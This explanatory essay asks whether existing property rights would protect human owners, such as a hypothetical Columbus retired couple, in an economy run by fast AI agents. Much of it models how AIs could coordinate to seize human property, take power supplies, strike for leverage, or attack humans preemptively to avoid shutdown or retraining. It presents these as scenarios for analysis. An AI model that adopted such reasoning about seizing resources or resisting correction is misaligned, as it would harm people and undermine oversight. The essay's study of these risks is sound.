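# Would existing property rights protect human owners in an economy run by fast AI agents?

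## What human owners hold and what it would mean to protect it

A property right is a claim to use an asset, sell it, exclude others from it or draw income from it, which a state or some other authority will enforce. People hold such claims in the form of shares, houses, bonds and pensions. Most people of working age live on wages and treat property as a supplement. If AI agents (AI systems that pursue goals over many steps) came to do most economic work, wages would dwindle, and people who could live on what they own would do so.

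Legislators and judges made the rules of ownership for people who all think at roughly the same pace. A fast AI agent acts many times faster than a person. The speed ratio measures this gap as the number of years of human-pace thought or activity that an agent completes in one calendar year. An agent with a ratio of 100 does a century of human-pace work in a year. Whether existing rules would still protect human owners in an economy run by such agents is a question for law and economics as much as for computer science.

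### One household's claims

A hypothetical retired couple in Columbus, Ohio, has $400,000 in an index fund, which buys the shares of every company on a published list. They also own a $350,000 house with no mortgage, and a former private employer pays them a pension of $20,000 a year. Twenty years of those payments, discounted at 5%, are worth about $250,000 today, so their total wealth is about $1 million. Apart from the house, they are passive owners, meaning they live on assets that others manage.

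The house is the simplest of the three. A deed in the county recorder's office names the couple as owners, and buyers and lenders search those records to check who owns it. If a stranger moved in or filed a forged deed, the couple would ask a court for a ruling, and a sheriff's deputy would carry it out.

The index fund involves more intermediaries. The couple's broker records how many shares of the fund they own. The fund owns shares in several hundred companies and leaves them with a custodian, an institution that holds assets or keeps ownership records for others. The custodian has an account at the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which Markets Media's *DTCC Surpasses $100tr in Assets Under Custody* describes as the central depository for American equities, corporate bonds and municipal bonds. The companies' own registers show the name of Cede and Co., DTC's nominee, rather than the couple's.

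Dividends come back down the same chain. *DTC Q2 2026 Financial Statements* (2026), published by DTC's parent company, DTCC, show $6.4 billion of cash awaiting distribution at the end of June 2026, nearly ten times the amount six months earlier. The balance varies with when DTC receives dividends, interest and redemption payments and when it passes them on. New York State's financial regulator, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervise DTC.

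The couple's pension is a claim on the plan for a monthly sum. Trustees hold the plan's investments. If the employer fails and the plan runs short, a federal insurer covers most private pensions of this kind, up to a limit.

All three claims therefore depend on a record, someone who keeps it honestly, a court that will hear disputes, and a state willing to enforce the court's judgments against anyone who resists. Owners think least about the state, which can also threaten their property. Both governments and private forces have expropriated owners, meaning they took property without adequate payment.

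The Federal Reserve's *Recent Developments* (2026) puts the net worth of American households and nonprofit organisations at $195.9 trillion at the end of June 2026, a record 8.28 times annual disposable income. Shares ($74.0 trillion), owner-occupied homes ($49.8 trillion) and pension promises like the couple's ($16.7 trillion) make up nearly two thirds of household assets. These totals are a poor guide to what a typical family owns because, as the Federal Reserve notes, higher-income households own a disproportionate part of the shares.

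Owners hold much of this through intermediaries. FRED's *Households and Nonprofit Organizations; Indirectly Held Corporate Equities; Asset, Level* (2026), a Federal Reserve data series, shows that households held $20.6 trillion of equities indirectly at the end of 2025, mostly through mutual funds, retirement accounts and life insurance. That was roughly a third of all the shares they owned. The figure understates how far owners depend on other people's records, because it leaves out the pension promises and the shares that investors hold "directly", which they normally hold through a broker, who holds them through DTC. DTCC valued the securities held at its depository in 2025 at $114 trillion, which includes the holdings of institutions as well as households.

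### Five meanings of "protected"

Someone who asks whether the couple's property would be safe could have any of five things in mind.

| What survives | What that means for the couple |
|---|---|
| Title | The legally recognised records still show them, or the institutions that hold assets for them, as the owners |
| Income | Dividends and pension payments keep arriving |
| Purchasing power | Their money still buys the food, heating and medical care it buys now |
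| Share of total wealth | Their $1 million, or whatever it becomes, remains about the same fraction of everything that anyone owns |
| Control | They can still decide what happens to their assets: who lives in the house, how the shares vote, when to sell |

The couple could easily keep their title and lose their income. Suppose that new firms outside the index take customers from the companies inside it. The old companies stop paying dividends and their share prices fall. Every register would still be correct, from the broker's up to the one that names Cede and Co.

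The pension can keep paying the same income while losing purchasing power. If it isn't adjusted for inflation and prices rise by 7% a year, the $20,000 cheque will still arrive on time after ten years but will buy about half of what it does now.

An owner can grow richer while her share of total wealth falls, as happened to many Americans in the spring of 2026. According to Federal Reserve figures, the value of household equities rose by about 17% between the end of March and the end of June, the value of homes by about 2%, and total net worth by 7%. If a neighbour of the couple owned only an average house, she became slightly richer in dollars but lost about 4% of her share of household wealth in those three months, although nobody took anything from her. Over a longer and stranger boom, the effect could be far larger. If total wealth grew tenfold while the couple's doubled, their share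 would fall to a fifth of what it had been.

A smaller share causes owners no hardship if the goods they want are cheap and plentiful. But it means they can buy less of anything in fixed supply, such as land in a particular city, and it weakens their political influence, which tends to follow relative wealth.

The couple have already given up most of their control. The fund's manager votes their shares and the pension's trustees choose its investments, so the couple control only the house. If Ohio forced them to sell the house to make way for a road and paid its full value, they would lose title and control but keep their purchasing power. That would not count as expropriation, because the payment would be adequate.

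So property rights may protect title but not the other four. Purchasing power probably matters most to a retired couple. Share and control matter less from month to month, but they affect whether owners could defend the rest if someone tried to change the rules.

### Agents as property and agents as owners

An economy in which AI agents do most of the work could take two different forms. In one, people and firms own the agents. An agent is then capital, like a delivery van, and whatever it earns goes to its owner. The couple gain to the extent that their index fund holds the companies that own the agents. The risks to them are other people with better agents and poor service from the agents their own bank or fund manager uses.

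In the other case, agents own property themselves. An agent that can keep its earnings can save and invest them, and can outbid the couple for land or electricity. It never has to retire, and it might run as many copies of itself as it can pay for. Human owners' share of wealth could shrink towards zero even if all their property titles remained valid.

American law currently allows only the first. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) explains that AI systems are not legal persons, so they cannot bear rights and duties. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein, adds that AI systems are therefore the property of the companies that create them, and that a contract between a person and an AI system is unenforceable at best. A legal person need not be human, since corporations own property, sign contracts and pay damages. Salib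 and Goldstein would give advanced AI systems the same basic rights, arguing that agents with something to gain from trade would have a reason to keep the peace.

Several state legislatures have instead banned AI personhood: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. By AI Frontiers' count in September 2026, lawmakers had introduced such bills in 12 states, including these four. The early bills were mainly aimed at campaigns for the rights of animals and rivers, and AI was one item on a list. Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023) reported the North Dakota ban and said that AI had no desire to buy property any time soon.

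State laws denying AI legal personhood differ in wording. The Utah Legislature (2024) forbade any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI. Its definition of legal personhood covers the rights of both an individual and "a person other than an individual", which appears to rule out corporate-style rights too. Tennessee's law, which the law firm Orrick dates to 23 April 2026, changes the definition of "person" in the state's code to exclude AI, algorithms, software programs, computer hardware and any type of machine, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

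In Ohio, the couple's own state, House Bill 469 would explicitly prohibit AI systems from owning property, holding a leadership position in a business or bearing liability, according to Strohacker (2025) in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*. The bill is unlikely to pass soon. Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, reported on 9 November that lawmakers would probably miss their December deadline for AI rules of any kind. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a ban by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), but the state is not among the four that have enacted one. In June, High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) described a law on AI in schools as one of the state's few AI regulations.

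AI Frontiers and The Regulatory Review both published these accounts as arguments against the bans, but the legal position they describe is not in dispute. The statutes change little today because AI systems already had no rights. Their main effect, as AI Frontiers notes, is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood case by case. In a challenge to Utah's ban that was pending in June 2026, the Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, has argued that the ban breaches the separation of powers.

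The bans give human owners narrow protection. They may keep agents from becoming rival title-holders in four states, for as long as those states keep the laws. They do not apply to a firm whose agents out-trade a pension fund, or to an adviser whose agent steers clients into costly products. AI Frontiers also notes that the laws leave open whether AI agents can run a corporation, which has full property rights. Ohio's bill would narrow that gap by barring AI from leadership positions. Even without legal status, a sufficiently capable agent might amass wealth by directing assets held in someone else's name, since control can separate from title for agents as it has for the couple.

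### Delegates, expectations and odds

The couple's reliance on managers is an example of the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you, and knows more than you, to serve your interests. "Agent" here means any delegate, human or machine. A fund manager who charges the couple an extra 1% takes $4,000 a year, and they can't object until they notice. Financiers count such charges in basis points, or hundredths of 1%. Each basis point costs this couple $40 a year, and a charge of only a few is easy to miss.

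Ownership also depends on what people expect of one another. A focal point is an arrangement that people settle on because each expects the others to, as when two friends who get separated in a railway station both head for the big clock. A bank lends against a house in Columbus because it expects courts, buyers and other banks to treat the county's register as decisive, and they do so for much the same reason. Such an arrangement can last for centuries without anyone testing it by force, but it can collapse quickly once enough powerful parties expect it to.

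A hazard rate measures that danger as the chance per unit of time that expropriation happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate is a steady 1% a year, the couple have a 74% chance of getting through a 30-year retirement without expropriation. At 5% a year, the chance is 21%. Their risk therefore depends heavily on whether the rate applies to each year of the owners' time or each year of the agents' faster time.

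The case for optimism, which comes first, is that agents might leave human property alone because they would want the same records and courts for themselves. The history of earlier owners who lost power then gives a rough idea of the odds, and a calculation shows how the agents' speed might change those odds per calendar year. Five ways owners could lose come next, each of which threatens something different. Faster traders could skim an owner's returns. New wealth could arise where existing owners have no claim, which would shrink their share. Agents that owners hire could misuse the control they are given. Slow courts, registers and custodians could leave title in doubt. Lobbying or elections could change the rules that all five kinds of protection depend on.

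## Why AI agents might leave human property alone

Some people think AI agents would leave the Columbus couple's index fund alone even if they were strong enough to take it. They usually argue that if the agents relied on the same records and courts as the couple, excluding humans from protection would weaken those institutions for the agents too. Few base their view on the agents being kind. The argument has developed in stages since 2009.

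### One law for robots and retirees

The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of this argument after a workshop where most of the experts agreed that future robots (a word he used for AI systems too) must have the right values. Hanson thought this missed the larger point. He asked readers to imagine having to emigrate. Most would look for a country that wanted their skills, sold good things cheaply and kept theft in check, rather than choose one by how its people answer a survey about values. Someone retiring abroad would care less about the demand for their skills, but just as much about theft.

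Hanson expected people to end up like retirees, with little work to sell once robots are vastly more capable. They would mostly need robots that are law-abiding enough to respect their property. His main condition was that robots use the same law with humans that they use to keep the peace among themselves. If they do, he thought, humans' "retirement income" could buy a comfortable, if not central, place in a very rich world.

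Hanson gave little reason to expect robots to stick to a single law, but Katja Grace, an AI researcher who at first found the idea unlikely, offered an argument for it. She considers a group in which nobody is stronger than all the others combined. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants until another coalition displaces it, and the fighting harms everyone. Law can prevent this because the members of a very large group commit in advance to side with whoever is under attack, so an attacker faces the majority, however weak the victim is.

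Human property would be protected only if that majority holds together. Grace gave two reasons why it might, neither of which assumes anything about human nature. First, conspiracy is dangerous, because anyone who wants to plunder a minority must recruit a majority in secret, and each person they approach has good reason to report them. Second, the plunderers would afterwards belong to a smaller group with a precedent for plundering minorities, and the next victims would have to come from within that group. If this is right, humans could keep their property despite being weak, because enough powerful agents upholding the law would protect even people who do nothing to enforce it.

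### Property as a focal point

Grace's point about precedent is the core of Assadi's argument in *The case for AI property rights*, last revised in January 2026. Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI labs, treats secure property as a focal point. In this account, it is enough that each owner expects an attack on one to make the others less safe, even if the owners dislike one another, differ in strength or never trade.

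Assadi's example is Alaska, whose wealth he estimates at roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. They have some affection for Alaskans, but Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because everyone else would wonder who was next. People who expect to lose what they build stop building, so those who seized the wealth would find less to buy with it. He cites the Soviet policy of War Communism, among other historical cases, as evidence that the damage would be severe.

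It is easier to explain why other Americans would leave Alaskans' property alone than why AI agents would leave human property alone. A trillion dollars is about half of one per cent of the net worth that the Federal Reserve reports for American households and nonprofits, so anyone seizing it would gain little compared with what they would put at risk. In AXRP's podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, the host Daniel Filan raised another difference. Americans can easily picture themselves in an Alaskan's position, but an AI that does useful work may not see itself as similar to a human who does none.

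Assadi argues that AIs may leave human property alone because they become obsolete too. Suppose there are weak, middling and strong AIs, and the weak ones still have jobs. If the others take human property on the grounds that humans no longer work, the weak AIs learn that they will lose their own savings when they lose their jobs. The middling ones can draw the same conclusion if they expect better AIs to replace them. Even the strongest, which have no stronger AIs to fear, might hold back because the weaker AIs could respond with what Assadi calls a general strike, or at least demand higher wages from employers they no longer trusted.

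Filan wondered whether this fear would last, because designers might make AIs easy to upgrade, and progress might stop once machines were as efficient as physics allows. Assadi replied that fashions and forms of business would keep changing, so even a perfectly engineered AI could lose its market, though he called this speculative.

The argument also requires agents to own property. Current American law does not let them, so they have no savings to protect. Assadi would therefore give AIs with lasting, consistent goals the right to refuse work, earn wages and hold land, shares and bonds. He did not think the models available at the start of 2026 qualified.

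### A game in which trade beats war

Salib and Goldstein use game theory to reach a similar proposal, but their version does not require many AIs. They model humans and AIs as two players, each of which can either ignore the other or attack by trying to disempower it permanently. Humans could attack simply by switching the AIs off or retraining them. The payoffs are in invented units.

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
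|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Salib and Goldstein think that current law, which lets owners delete or retrain an AI at will, creates a prisoner's dilemma between humans and AIs. If the AIs hold back, the humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. If the AIs attack, the humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. Attacking is better in both cases, and the AIs face the same choice. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if both had held back.

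Salib and Goldstein argue that a treaty would not prevent a war between humans and AIs, because the loser would have no court left to sue in. They argue that a bare right not to be switched off would also fail, because humans would lose whatever the AIs gained from it, and the AIs would expect humans to withdraw it eventually. They propose giving AIs the basic rights that corporations have, which would allow small exchanges, such as computing time for a vaccine, that an ordinary court can enforce. In their model, each completed exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained from a successful surprise attack, which would have ended the exchanges.

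The model leaves out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would, in general, only mean that more rounds were needed. With their numbers, that is true only if the discount is very small. If each round counts for 0.06% less than the one before, an endless series of 3s is worth exactly 5,000, and at any higher rate it is worth less. For parties that trade daily, that is a discount of about 20% a year, and most agents would be more patient than that. Almost no one would be patient enough if they traded only once a year. Since the numbers are only schematic, the useful conclusion is the general one that trade deters attack when it is frequent or valuable compared with what an attacker could take.

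Even when trade is possible, peace is not guaranteed, because peaceful exchange and mutual attack are both stable outcomes. Each side's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. Salib and Goldstein think law can make peace more likely by signalling that humans intend to cooperate. This part of their argument resembles Assadi's, with law as the focal point.

The arguments differ over what humans must offer. Salib and Goldstein's argument requires people to have something that AIs want. At first this can be property, but once trade has moved that property to the AIs, human labour has to be worth buying. They think it might be, even if AIs do every job better. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but she pays an accountant $300 because doing it herself would lose her $500 in billing. Similarly, an AI that was short of computer chips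 might pay people to look after its servers so that it could use the chips for more valuable work. But people need energy to live, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to take the power supply for itself.

This offers little protection to a retired couple with no labour to sell. Assadi argues that even "pure rentiers" would be safe, because robbing them would frighten other owners.

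Assadi also differs from Salib and Goldstein on alignment, the task of getting an AI to want what its makers intend. They take the AIs' goals as given, while he argues that a right to wages would improve those goals, because a company would recover its training costs only if the AI chose to repay them. Filan objected that a company able to produce such an AI could also make it do anything else the company wanted, so property rights would add little. Assadi agreed that they would be much less useful if alignment were guaranteed to last. But he expects the first AIs to be easy to align and later ones to drift out of alignment, so that people's safety would gradually have to depend on the property system instead.

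### When seizure would pay

A simple model illustrates how much the fear of being the next victim can deter AIs from seizing human property. None of its numbers is an estimate. Humans hold a share *h* of all wealth, and a number of equally strong AIs hold the rest. If the AIs seized the human share, they would split it among themselves, but each would face an added chance *p* of being the next victim and losing everything. The seizure would also destroy a fraction *d* of the economy's value, because others would work and invest less.

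Before the seizure the AIs hold 1 − *h* between them. Afterwards they hold everything that is left, 1 − *d*, and each keeps its part with probability 1 − *p*. Seizure therefore pays only if

(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) > 1 − *h*

The table gives the chance of being next at which AIs would stop gaining from it.

| Lost output (*d*) | Humans hold 5% | Humans hold 20% | Humans hold 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 20% | 50% |
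| 3% | 2.1% | 17.5% | 48.5% |
| 10% | Seizure never pays | 11.1% | 44.4% |

A slight fear of being the next victim is enough to deter AIs from seizing human property when humans hold only 5% of the total. If humans hold half, each AI would have to believe it had nearly an even chance of being next, and AIs that have just acted together successfully are unlikely to fear each other that much.

The lost output could be larger than it sounds, because an asset's value depends on how fast its income is expected to grow. If investors discount future income at 8% a year and expect it to grow by 3%, an asset is worth 20 times its annual income. If a seizure cut expected growth to 2%, the asset would be worth 16.7 times its income, or one sixth less. With *d* at one sixth, a 4% chance of being next would deter AIs from taking even a 20% share.

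Humans are safest in this model when they own little, but today they own almost everything. If they held 95% and a seizure destroyed a tenth of output, AIs would gain from it unless each put its chance of being the next target above 94%. The most dangerous time would therefore come early, when agents were strong but did not yet own much. People would then have to rely on other defences, mainly on the chance that a seizure would fail, which deters in the same way as *p*. This gives Assadi one reason to want AIs to own property before they become powerful. He expects them to hold most property eventually anyway, through higher earnings and ordinary saving. As the couple's share of total wealth shrank, their title would become more secure.

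If some AIs are stronger than others, the strongest might gain by taking everyone else's property, even if taking only humans' property would leave them worse off. Suppose the strongest AIs fear nobody and own 60% of wealth, while weaker AIs own 35% and humans own 5%. Taking the human share would raise the strongest AIs' holdings to 65%, but they would lose overall if a strike cut their output by more than 7.7%. Taking everything would raise their holdings to 100%, and they would gain unless the economy lost more than 40% of its value. Filan noted that they would also be tempted by the chance to run more copies of themselves on captured computers. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might wreck the computers first. He added that if small models suit simple, repetitive jobs, the victors would only have to build new ones.

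### One AI that needs nobody

An AI agent that takes human property has reason to fear being next only if others are strong enough to take its own. As Grace pointed out, an agent more powerful than the rest of the world combined needs no allies to form a majority. Assadi concedes that property rights would not restrain such an agent, or a tightly coordinated society of AIs that quickly outgrew everyone else.

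Salib and Goldstein's argument holds up better here. They suggest that the first AI of this kind might count as a single actor, despite having millions of copies, if the copies shared goals and could coordinate. Such an AI could still have reason to trade with people if it needed human labour or stood to lose something in a fight. To be free of both constraints, it would have to win while losing almost nothing, before people could destroy the things it wanted. That would be difficult, but their argument doesn't rule it out.

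Assadi is optimistic because he thinks a sudden leap is unlikely. He puts the chance of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves its own software ever faster on a fixed stock of chips, at 5–10%. He starts from a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, in which *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates. Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that *r* has exceeded 1 in recent AI research. He then lowers the odds because, in an explosion, the number of chips would be fixed and AIs would have to generate all their own data.

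Assadi calls the underlying estimates "extremely noisy", and he made his own before most of the progress of 2026. Someone who put the chance at 50% could accept the rest of his reasoning and still expect property rights to be useless about half the time. In the interview, he put the overall risk of something like extinction or human slavery at 5–10% if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they did not.

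Power could also concentrate without an intelligence explosion. Grace observed that three agents who were together as powerful as everyone else combined would find a takeover much easier to organise than millions of agents would. The number of agents that can act independently may therefore matter more to human owners than the agents' intelligence.

### AIs that make better bargains

Suppose instead that there are many AIs, but they coordinate far better than people. They might agree to seize human property once, divide it and never seize property again. If they could trust one another to keep that agreement, *p* would fall to zero.

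Assadi's reply comes from bargaining theory, which tries to explain why rational parties fight over something they could divide. In Salib and Goldstein's example, two equally strong sides contest a stock of resources, and a war would destroy 20% of it. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so both should prefer any settlement that gives them more than 40%. Bargaining theorists offer two main reasons why they might fight anyway. The parties may have private information about their strength that they can't credibly reveal without giving up an advantage. Or they may be unable to commit to a settlement, as when a side that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep to the terms later.

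A conspiracy of AIs would face both problems. Its members would have to agree on how strong each of them was, and then trust one another not to turn on the weakest after they had dispossessed the humans. Assadi argues that they could not solve this by showing one another their source code, as some people imagine, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves and can't be checked like a contract. The AIs might jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI to enforce the agreement, but one of them could hide a back door in it, and the less able might be unable to inspect it.

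Filan was less sure. Developers can log an AI's training data and examine its internals far more easily than anyone can examine a brain, and AIs might run accurate simulations of one another before dealing. He also pointed out that language gave humans a leap in coordination that other animals never made, and he thought it would be a strange coincidence if no further leap were possible.

People don't trade with ants, which raises the worry that AIs won't trade with people. Assadi borrows Grace's explanation that we don't trade with ants because we can't communicate with them. Ants could clean the insides of pipes if they understood the offer, and AIs can talk to us. He also says that large differences in sophistication do no harm within a single legal system, since Amazon does not rob a man selling ice cream on the beach. But the ice-cream seller lives under a state stronger than Amazon.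 His safety is good evidence for Hanson's claim that shared law protects the weak, though we can learn little from it about who would enforce the law against the AIs.

Commitment problems might keep AIs from conspiring, but they also make peace between AIs and humans harder. Salib and Goldstein note that people who expect AIs to grow stronger have a reason to attack early, because no promise the AIs make now can bind them later.

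A peaceful settlement also might not leave human owners with what they had. If the AIs in the example had a 95% chance of winning, war would be worth 76% of the resources to them and 4% to the humans, and both sides would prefer any settlement that left humans with between 4% and 24%. If humans owned half of everything, the AIs could demand most of that half, and humans would do better to agree than to fight. Bargaining theory alone gives rational parties a reason to avoid war, but no reason to keep the existing division of property. They would have a reason to keep it only if redrawing the division itself caused losses, as Assadi claims it does.

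### A line between humans and AIs

Grace's most serious worry is that AIs could join together to rob humans even if no AI were dominant and AIs were not unusually good at coordinating. If the split between humans and AIs is the one obvious dividing line in society, everyone can guess which side others will take. An AI could then propose the robbery at less risk, because it could expect other AIs to join in. Afterwards, the AIs would have less to fear from the precedent, because no other dividing line would be as clear and the robbery would look like a special case.

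In the model, a clear dividing line pushes *p* towards zero. Even when humans hold only 5%, seizure would then be profitable as long as it cost less than 5% of output. Filan suggested a different line, between those who do useful work and those who do none, which has much the same effect.

Grace's remedy is to blur the boundary from the start, with many kinds of AI, mixtures of human and machine, friendships and business between humans and AIs, and one law for all. Assadi adds that most natural divisions between groups never lead to war, and that mixed coalitions of humans and AIs could just as conceivably oppose each other. He thinks denying AIs rights is the surest way to make the boundary matter, because a shared grievance would unite the AIs. If so, the state bans on AI personhood have a drawback, because they write into law the boundary that Grace wants to blur.

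This objection is the hardest of the three to answer because it requires only that AIs know they are not human, and they will know that however mixed their workplaces are. The best practical reply may lie in how people hold their wealth. If AIs owned units in the couple's index fund, the same nominee would hold the fund's shares in companies for both. Anyone seizing the human holdings would have to go through the records of thousands of brokers to separate them from the rest, and would disrupt the AIs' own holdings in the process. Land and houses registered in people's own names would not have this protection.

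### What keeps retirees safe

Hanson's comparison is reassuring only if whatever protects retirees today would also protect humans among AIs. That protection may come from law, affection, votes and everyone's expectation of growing old. These usually work together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

Grace noted that most people have no wish to rob the elderly, so the fact that they don't is poor evidence for the power of law. A better test is how well the law protects people whom the majority would gladly rob. Grace's examples were criminals, certain foreigners at certain times, hated minorities and the dead. They often fare terribly compared with everyone else, though Grace guessed, without having studied it closely, that they fare much better than they would with no law at all. Affection apparently accounts for much of the protection that other people get. AIs may come to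 feel affection for humans, and Assadi said that Anthropic's model Claude already does. Filan replied that this is weak evidence about models from other companies.

Votes seem less essential to protecting property. Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies and non-citizens have secure contracts and property in the United States although they cannot vote in many or all elections. They think governments do not tax these groups to ruin because that would destroy the benefits of dealing with them. Governments would not lose the same benefits by taxing retirees heavily, so votes may matter more to retirees than to a foreign manufacturer. Human owners would presumably keep their votes, which would help for as long as elected governments could control the agents.

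The expectation of ageing fits the argument best because it doesn't depend on kindness. A 30-year-old worker who supports confiscating pensions is giving up her own. Expecting to become obsolete could give AIs a similar reason to protect owners, although Assadi doesn't rely much on the comparison because people have special norms about the old. No AI expects to become human the way nearly every worker expects to become old, so an AI would have to see itself as one of a wider class of owners who no longer work. It would also have to expect to keep its savings when its working life ended, rather than be upgraded or deleted. Because the agents are fast, the protection would have to last through far more years of their activity than of the owners' lives, an objection associated with the economist Bryan Caplan.

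### The dispute over owning galaxies

In *On owning galaxies* (2026), the AI safety researcher Simon Lermen attacked this whole line of thought by criticizing the view that shares in OpenAI will soon be exchangeable for moons and galaxies. He attributed the view to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner and, perhaps, the blogger Scott Alexander, and blamed it on "a huge lack of imagination for the future".

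Alexander replied that he was defending the survival of property as one scenario among many. He agreed that nobody would own anything if AI were misaligned. An AI devoted to the moral good might redistribute all wealth, but he saw no company trying to build one. He had in mind an AI that follows its "spec", the developer's document setting out how its models should behave. A chief executive who wanted to rewrite the spec to seize power would have to get past the alignment team, the shareholders and the government. Obedient AIs would then advise the existing authorities through the transition. Money might keep its value, partly because the people in charge would be rich and partly because nobody would have time to replace the system.

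In Alexander's account, unlike Assadi's, property survives because AIs obey people who want it to survive. The AIs need not own anything or fear losing anything, so his reasoning suits a world in which firms still own the agents. It also makes human owners depend on alignment working, a dependence Hanson and Assadi had hoped to avoid.

Lermen found such obedience hard to believe. He asked readers to imagine being a superintelligence that could keep the universe or hand it to the less capable species that had built it. Even if the AI did obey, he thought a very small inner circle, perhaps one person, would probably be in control, which made arguing about today's shareholdings silly. He conceded that Alexander's position was easier to defend than the others, because Alexander thought the scenario unlikely and still put AI safety first.

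Others in the discussion asked whether that inner circle would have any reason to divide the gains by shareholding. One participant thought it more than 90% likely that a superintelligence would ignore property rights. In the remaining cases, he suggested, a board that felt answerable to its shareholders might divide the gains that way. Another replied that people who had just conspired to take over the world would more naturally split it equally among themselves, since their shareholdings would differ and many of the largest shareholders might be outsiders. The Columbus couple would have a claim only if the gains were divided by shareholding and their index fund held the company's shares.

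## What happened to earlier owners who lost power

People who expect AI agents to leave human property alone are predicting how a new kind of actor would behave. The closest evidence is what happened to earlier property owners when others around them grew stronger, richer or better organised.

These cases need careful handling because of how writers chose them. Historians return to Native American land because its owners lost so much of it. Assadi picked most of his examples, including British India, the Cherokees and Tasmania, to support a theory about when expropriation happens. Economists can trace rich families across centuries only if those families left records and descendants. National stock markets come closest to a full list of winners and losers, so they are the best basis for estimating how often owners lose everything.

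### Native American land and Osage oil

In 1887 Native American tribes held about 138 million acres, mostly as common property. That year Congress passed the General Allotment Act, under which officials divided reservations into private plots, typically 160 acres for the head of a family and less for others. The federal government was to hold each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the owner could not sell it and paid no property tax. The government bought the remaining land, which it called surplus, and opened it to settlers.

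When Congress ended allotment in 1934, about 48 million acres remained. Around 60 million had been lost as surplus. Individual owners had lost another 27 million, or two thirds of all the land allotted to them, through sales, debts and unpaid taxes. From 1906 officials could end the trust early for owners they judged competent, and they sometimes did so for people who had not asked. The land then became taxable, and counties auctioned it if the owner could not pay the tax.

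Most of this land changed hands with proper paperwork. The average loss was only 2.2% a year, so the losses recorded in any single year might not have looked like confiscation. Treaties did not reliably protect the tribes either. The Kiowa leader Lone Wolf sued because the government had taken land without the consent that a treaty required, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1903 that Congress could override the treaty.

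Families whose land stayed in trust kept their title but depended on the federal government as trustee. Elouise Cobell, a banker from the Blackfeet tribe, sued the government in 1996 because it could not account for the income it had collected from their land. The government agreed in 2009 to settle the case for $3.4 billion.

The Osage of Oklahoma started from a much stronger position. They had bought their reservation, and when Congress divided the surface land in 1906, they kept the oil and gas underneath as common property. Each of the 2,229 people on the tribe's roll received a headright, an equal share of the royalties. By 1923 the tribe was earning about $30 million a year, making its members among the richest people in the world.

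Congress left the headrights in place but restricted what their owners could do with the money. County courts appointed guardians, usually local white businessmen and lawyers, for Osage adults whom officials considered unable to manage their own affairs. David Grann, in *Killers of the Flower Moon* (2017), describes guardians who bought goods and resold them to their wards at inflated prices, or sent wards to particular shops in return for a cut. He cites a government estimate that guardians had stolen at least $8 million directly from their wards' accounts before 1925. Some white residents married into Osage families and had members of those families murdered to inherit their headrights. In 1925 Congress barred non-Osage people from inheriting headrights from anyone of at least half Osage ancestry.

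The Osage mostly kept title, and the royalties kept arriving, but they lost control of the income, and the people who controlled it could take it for themselves. The Columbus couple also have others manage most of their wealth, but they can change brokers or sell their fund. An Osage ward could not dismiss a guardian without persuading the court that had appointed him.

### The Cherokees and the Tasmanians

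By the 1820s the Cherokees had much of what someone might advise a weaker group to acquire: farms, a written constitution, a newspaper, and treaties in which the United States recognised their land. Georgia still wanted the land, especially after prospectors found gold there. The state declared its own laws in force on Cherokee territory and distributed the land to white settlers by lottery.

The Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia ignored the ruling, and President Andrew Jackson did not enforce it. In 1835 a small Cherokee faction signed a treaty giving up the land for $5 million, although the elected chief objected. Soldiers rounded up most of the remaining Cherokees in 1838, and perhaps 4,000 of about 16,000 people died during the removal.

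Assadi considers this a mistake by the expropriators. Thomas Jefferson wanted tribes to take up intensive farming, which would let them live on less land and sell the rest. In Assadi's account, this policy was working well with the Cherokees until Jackson abandoned it, partly out of racism and partly because the government lacked the police to keep settlers out. Other tribes then had less reason to trust American offers, which made later wars more costly.

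This may be right about the country as a whole, but it gives owners little reassurance. The settlers who won Cherokee farms in the lottery gained at once, while soldiers, taxpayers and other tribes bore the burden of later wars. An expropriation that is bad for the stronger side overall can still happen if the people who gain from it aren't the ones who are harmed. Jackson's lack of police is no more reassuring, since a government that can't restrain its own side can't protect anyone else's title.

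Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which taking everything clearly served the takers' interests. Rising seas had cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its people had far simpler tools than the British who arrived around 1800. He argues the British could not negotiate because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. The colonists killed many Tasmanians in a brief war and exiled most of the survivors.

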